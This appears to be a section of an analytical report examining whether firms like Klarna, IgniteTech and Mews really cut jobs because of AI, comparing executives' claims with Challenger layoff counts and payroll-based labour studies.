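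A company that shrinks this way doesn't choose which jobs disappear. If AI can do much of the accounting but the lawyers resign, Klarna has to hire a lawyer or find an accountant who can do legal work. Versatile employees are useful then, even if AI hasn't made them any better at their jobs.

Munis (2026) reported in *Klarna's CEO agrees with Dario Amodei* that Siemiatkowski expects Klarna to have fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030. If the company kept losing 20% of its staff a year and hired nobody, it would fall from 2,588 employees to 2,000 in about 14 months. So he must expect either a lot of new hiring or much lower attrition. He also thinks AI could never replace the employees who deal with large retailers such as Nike.

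Klarna's customer service chatbot is the best-known example of AI replacing people at the company, but it explains almost none of the fall in headcount. Klarna launched it in early 2024 and said it could do the work of 700 full-time agents, a figure it later raised to 800. According to Customer Experience Dive, those agents worked for outside customer service companies, so they were never part of Klarna's headcount of 6,075. Siemiatkowski said they moved on to other work and nobody lost a job.

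In May 2025 Klarna began hiring people for customer service again, and Siemiatkowski admitted that there had been "too much focus on cost". Many commentators concluded that the chatbot had failed, but he disagreed and told an interviewer quoted by OODA Loop that it still handled about 1.3 million customer requests a month. Klarna may need both, since a chatbot can tell customers whether they have paid while a person deals with a disputed refund. Klarna recruits some of the new agents from its own customers, who can work for a while and stop, like Uber drivers. If it doesn't count them as employees, it can add quite a lot of human work without raising its headcount.

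Klarna's operating expenses before credit losses rose by 8% in the first half of 2026 despite its smaller staff, while Bird's costs fell by about a third in 2025. Munis says Klarna has raised employees' pay by nearly 50%, which may be one reason. Klarna's *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) shows a net profit of $9 million for the quarter, but Klarna (2026) reported a loss of $65 million for the third quarter, on revenue of just over $1 billion.

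### IgniteTech

Eric Vaughan, IgniteTech's chief executive, told Fortune in August 2025 that he had replaced nearly 80% of his staff because they would not adopt AI. To persuade them, the company had first had employees work only on AI projects on Mondays and spent the equivalent of a fifth of its payroll on AI training. Many still refused, and technical staff resisted more than sales and marketing staff.

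These people lost their jobs for not using AI, not because AI could do their work. Vaughan hired others in their place, so the 80% is the share of staff he replaced, and the company could in principle have stayed the same size. He would not give Fortune an exact number. If Bird had done the same, it would still have about 1,000 employees.

By the end of 2024 IgniteTech had launched two AI products, and Vaughan reported an EBITDA margin of about 75%. The margin is weak evidence that replacing the staff worked, because IgniteTech's business is buying established software products, and a company can earn high margins on those without AI if it spends little on development. In 2025 IgniteTech bought Khoros, which makes software for online customer communities. Vaughan told Fortune that he would replace the staff again but did not recommend it to others.

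Vaughan and Vis both seem to have dismissed people who were good at their jobs. Vaughan wanted people who were willing to use AI, and Vis reportedly wanted people with skills in several fields. An experienced programmer who refused to use an AI tool in 2023 may have been stubborn, but quite likely had noticed that its code was bad.

### Mews

Mews, the closest case to Bird's, announced job cuts in July 2026. NL Times' *Amsterdam tech company Mews cuts 15 percent of jobs to drive AI* (2026) put the number at around 170, which implies a staff of about 1,130 before the cuts and 960 after. Mews was growing quickly and had raised $300 million in January.

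Its founder, Richard Valtr, told Skift that one worker or team can now be responsible for work that functional teams once passed between them. Vis's remarks about versatile employees depend on almost the same argument. The company's chief executive, Matthijs Welle, later told PhocusWire that employees who wanted to do exciting things with AI got stuck waiting for meetings, which slowed decisions.

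But a company can hold fewer meetings without dismissing anyone. The cuts also affected all teams and countries, although Mews largely spared customer-facing roles, according to Hotel Dive. If an AI tool had taken over one kind of work, such as software testing, most of the dismissals would probably have been in that area. Cuts across the whole company look more like a general decision to be smaller. Still, most teams have some people who mainly coordinate with other teams, and Mews would need fewer of them if Valtr is right.

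Valtr wrote that he wanted to act now, before "the landscape around us" had changed irreversibly. This was at least partly a prediction about AI, and five months is too short to tell whether it was right. Welle said that the layoffs had nothing to do with the funding. That may be true, but investors who have just valued a company at $2.5 billion expect it to become very profitable.

### Why an employer might exaggerate or play down AI

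All four companies had something to gain by crediting AI. Bird, IgniteTech and Mews sell software that they want businesses to see as part of an AI future, and Klarna was preparing to list its shares in New York, which it did in September 2025. A chief executive who says AI lets the company work with fewer people is promising higher profits, while one who blames the same dismissals on overhiring is admitting a past mistake. Investors don't always stay impressed by that promise, though. By February 2026 Klarna's shares had lost about 59% of their value since the listing.

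Employers also have reasons to say less about AI than they could. Siemiatkowski recalled that people were angry when Klarna announced what its chatbot could do, because they thought the company was laying off workers. He has accused other technology executives of avoiding the subject for fear of a similar backlash.

Dutch law can also affect whether an employer cites AI as the reason for layoffs. Employers have to consider retraining before dismissing staff, so if a company says AI has changed a job, the employee can argue that a few weeks of training would have been enough. A company that says it has closed a product line can defend the dismissals more easily.

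Employees who stay have little reason to report an AI tool's mistakes if they expect to be dismissed once it works. A billing clerk, for example, might notice that the tool gets Belgian invoices wrong and not tell the people who could fix it.

These motives can affect the same person at different times, which may be why Vis's remarks about automation in May and September 2026 are hard to reconcile. Both remarks may be honest, since a chief executive has some freedom to choose which of several true reasons to emphasise. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much that choice has distorted the account.

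Surveys of employers partly avoid this problem, because managers who answer anonymously aren't trying to impress investors. *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025) reports a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York of firms in its region. About 40% of service firms used AI, but only 1% had laid anyone off because of it in the previous six months. The survey is over a year old, and AI agents have improved quickly since then. It also counts firms rather than workers, so a firm that dismisses 5,000 people counts the same as a firm that dismisses one.

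Davenport and Srinivasan surveyed about 1,000 executives in December 2025 for Harvard Business Review's *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential—Not Its Performance* (2026). About a fifth said they had made large cuts in anticipation of what AI would do, but only 2% had made them because of AI they had put to use. Mews seems to belong at least partly to the group that cut in anticipation. An employer in that group can sincerely name AI as the reason for a job cut even though no AI tool is doing the work yet.

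Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) proposes a useful test of whether the employer can name the work that AI is changing. If it can't, the plan looks a lot like ordinary cost cutting. Klarna passes the test for customer service because it named the questions its chatbot answers, but answering them wasn't its own employees' job. Bird has described tasks its software can do, such as reviewing code and processing expenses, but hasn't connected them to particular job losses. Mews has mostly described a way of working rather than a set of tasks. A company could pass the test and still be exaggerating, since naming a task doesn't prove that AI does it well.

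### Counting the job cuts that employers attribute to AI

US-based employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas figures reported in 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). Challenger, an American firm that helps dismissed employees find new jobs, adds up the cuts employers announce each month and sorts them by the reasons given, but doesn't check whether those reasons are true.

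*Challenger Report* gives a total of 692,510 job cuts for all reasons (Blumenfeld, 2026). In the same months of the previous year, 54,694 cuts were attributed to AI (BenefitsPRO, 2025). The table's figures for August to October are differences between the published totals.

| Period | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to November 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 5% |
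| January to July 2026 | 477,033 | 112,713 | 24% |
| August to October 2026 | about 140,000 | about 8,700 | 6% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

AI's share rose partly because other cuts fell. Government job cuts dropped by 92%, from about 300,000 to 24,000. But excluding government cuts in both years, AI's share still rose from about 6% to 21%, so employers are clearly naming AI much more often. The count doesn't show whether employers are using AI to replace more people or now find it a more acceptable reason to give.

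The monthly figures also vary far more than the technology does. Revell (2026) reported in *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month* that AI was the most common reason for cuts in May, for the third month in a row. By October it accounted for only about 3% of the cuts, and in November the number attributed to it rose more than sixteenfold. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) noted that more employers outside the technology industry were linking cuts to automation.

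Procter & Gamble may account for most of the November figure. It said that month that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, up from 2,304 a year earlier, and employers in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, announced 15,790. This explanation assumes that most of the cuts in those two totals are the same jobs and that Challenger attributed them to AI. Many of the jobs will remain for years, and some will probably disappear when people retire. Product supply includes factories and warehouses, so much of the automation may be machinery that has little to do with generative AI.

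This count would not fully capture the job changes at any of the four companies. It leaves out the outside agents whose work Klarna's chatbot took over, as well as Klarna's attrition, because employers don't announce that they will leave a vacancy unfilled. It would include any announced dismissals at IgniteTech but not the hiring of replacements. Bird and Mews are based in Amsterdam, so most of their cuts fall outside a count of US-based employers. When an employer gives three reasons for cuts, as Vis did in May, whoever compiles the count has to decide which one to record.

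The number is also small compared with ordinary turnover. American employers lay off or discharge between 1.5 and 2 million people in a typical month, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, mostly without an announcement that Challenger would pick up. The 20,992 in November would be a little over 1% of that. Unemployment was 4.1% in October, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market analytics firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that her data does not show AI replacing workers on a large scale.

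### What the labour-market studies find

Studies that use payroll or hiring records don't depend on employers' explanations. Researchers first estimate how exposed each occupation is to AI, usually from how many of its tasks AI could do or speed up. Then they compare how employment changed in more and less exposed occupations after ChatGPT came out. Suppose employment of young people grows by 10% in nursing and other less exposed jobs but falls by 5% in programming and other more exposed jobs. The 15-percentage-point gap is an estimate of AI's effect, provided nothing else affected the two groups differently.

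*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford, gives the clearest sign of an effect. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This is a relative figure, so it doesn't mean that 19% of them were dismissed. If their peers' employment had grown by 10%, theirs would have fallen by about 11%.

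*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, used records from ADP, which runs payroll for many American employers, and found a gap of 13%. It compared workers within the same firms, so if a firm lost a big customer and cut every kind of job by 20%, those cuts wouldn't be counted as an effect of AI. But if a firm had hired far too many young programmers in 2021 and cut only those, the cuts could still be wrongly attributed to AI. This is a real possibility, because interest rates rose and technology companies stopped growing at about the time ChatGPT appeared. MessageBird, for example, cut jobs in 2022.

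The Banque de France (October 2026) found in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* that, since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others, but total headcount has not discernibly fallen. Both can be true because new hires are a small share of the workforce. If an occupation has 1,000 workers and employers give 30 young people permanent contracts each year, a 20% drop in that hiring means six fewer workers, or 0.6% of the total. A drop of that size is hard to detect in total headcount, though it matters a great deal to people looking for a first job.

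Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Hiring of young people fell in Canada too, but it also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that a weak economy or something else was hurting young people in general. AI could still have had a smaller effect as well, and the American result could partly reflect differences between the two countries, such as how quickly their employers adopted AI.

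The American and French studies fit a company like Klarna, which doesn't replace people who leave, better than one that dismisses most of its staff. The Canadian result is a reason to be cautious about even that comparison. None of the studies found a drop in employment close to Bird's across a whole occupation.

Vis could still be right about Bird, because these studies measure averages. Suppose 1,000 companies each employ 100 people in jobs exposed to AI. If AI lets 50 of those companies manage with 40 fewer people each, and the other 950 keep all their staff, employment falls by 2% overall. A good study would find that 2% drop, but it would not show whether a company like Bird had cut 40 jobs because of AI or because it had dropped a product.

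The American and French results are also hard to apply to Bird because they are about young workers, and Bird has not published how old its employees were or whom it stopped hiring. Dutch dismissal rules spread job losses across age groups, so if AI hurt young people's chances at Bird's Amsterdam office, the effect would show up mostly as fewer young people being hired.

It is just as hard to draw conclusions about the economy from Bird. Newspapers wrote about the company because an 88% fall in headcount is extraordinary, and they wouldn't have covered a company that used AI for three years and kept the same number of employees. Jobs also move between companies. A salesperson dismissed by Bird may now sell the same kind of software for Twilio, which would leave total employment unchanged. Or Bird's low prices may take customers from a competitor, which then has to dismiss people without having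 automated anything, and Bird's own cuts would understate the number of jobs lost.
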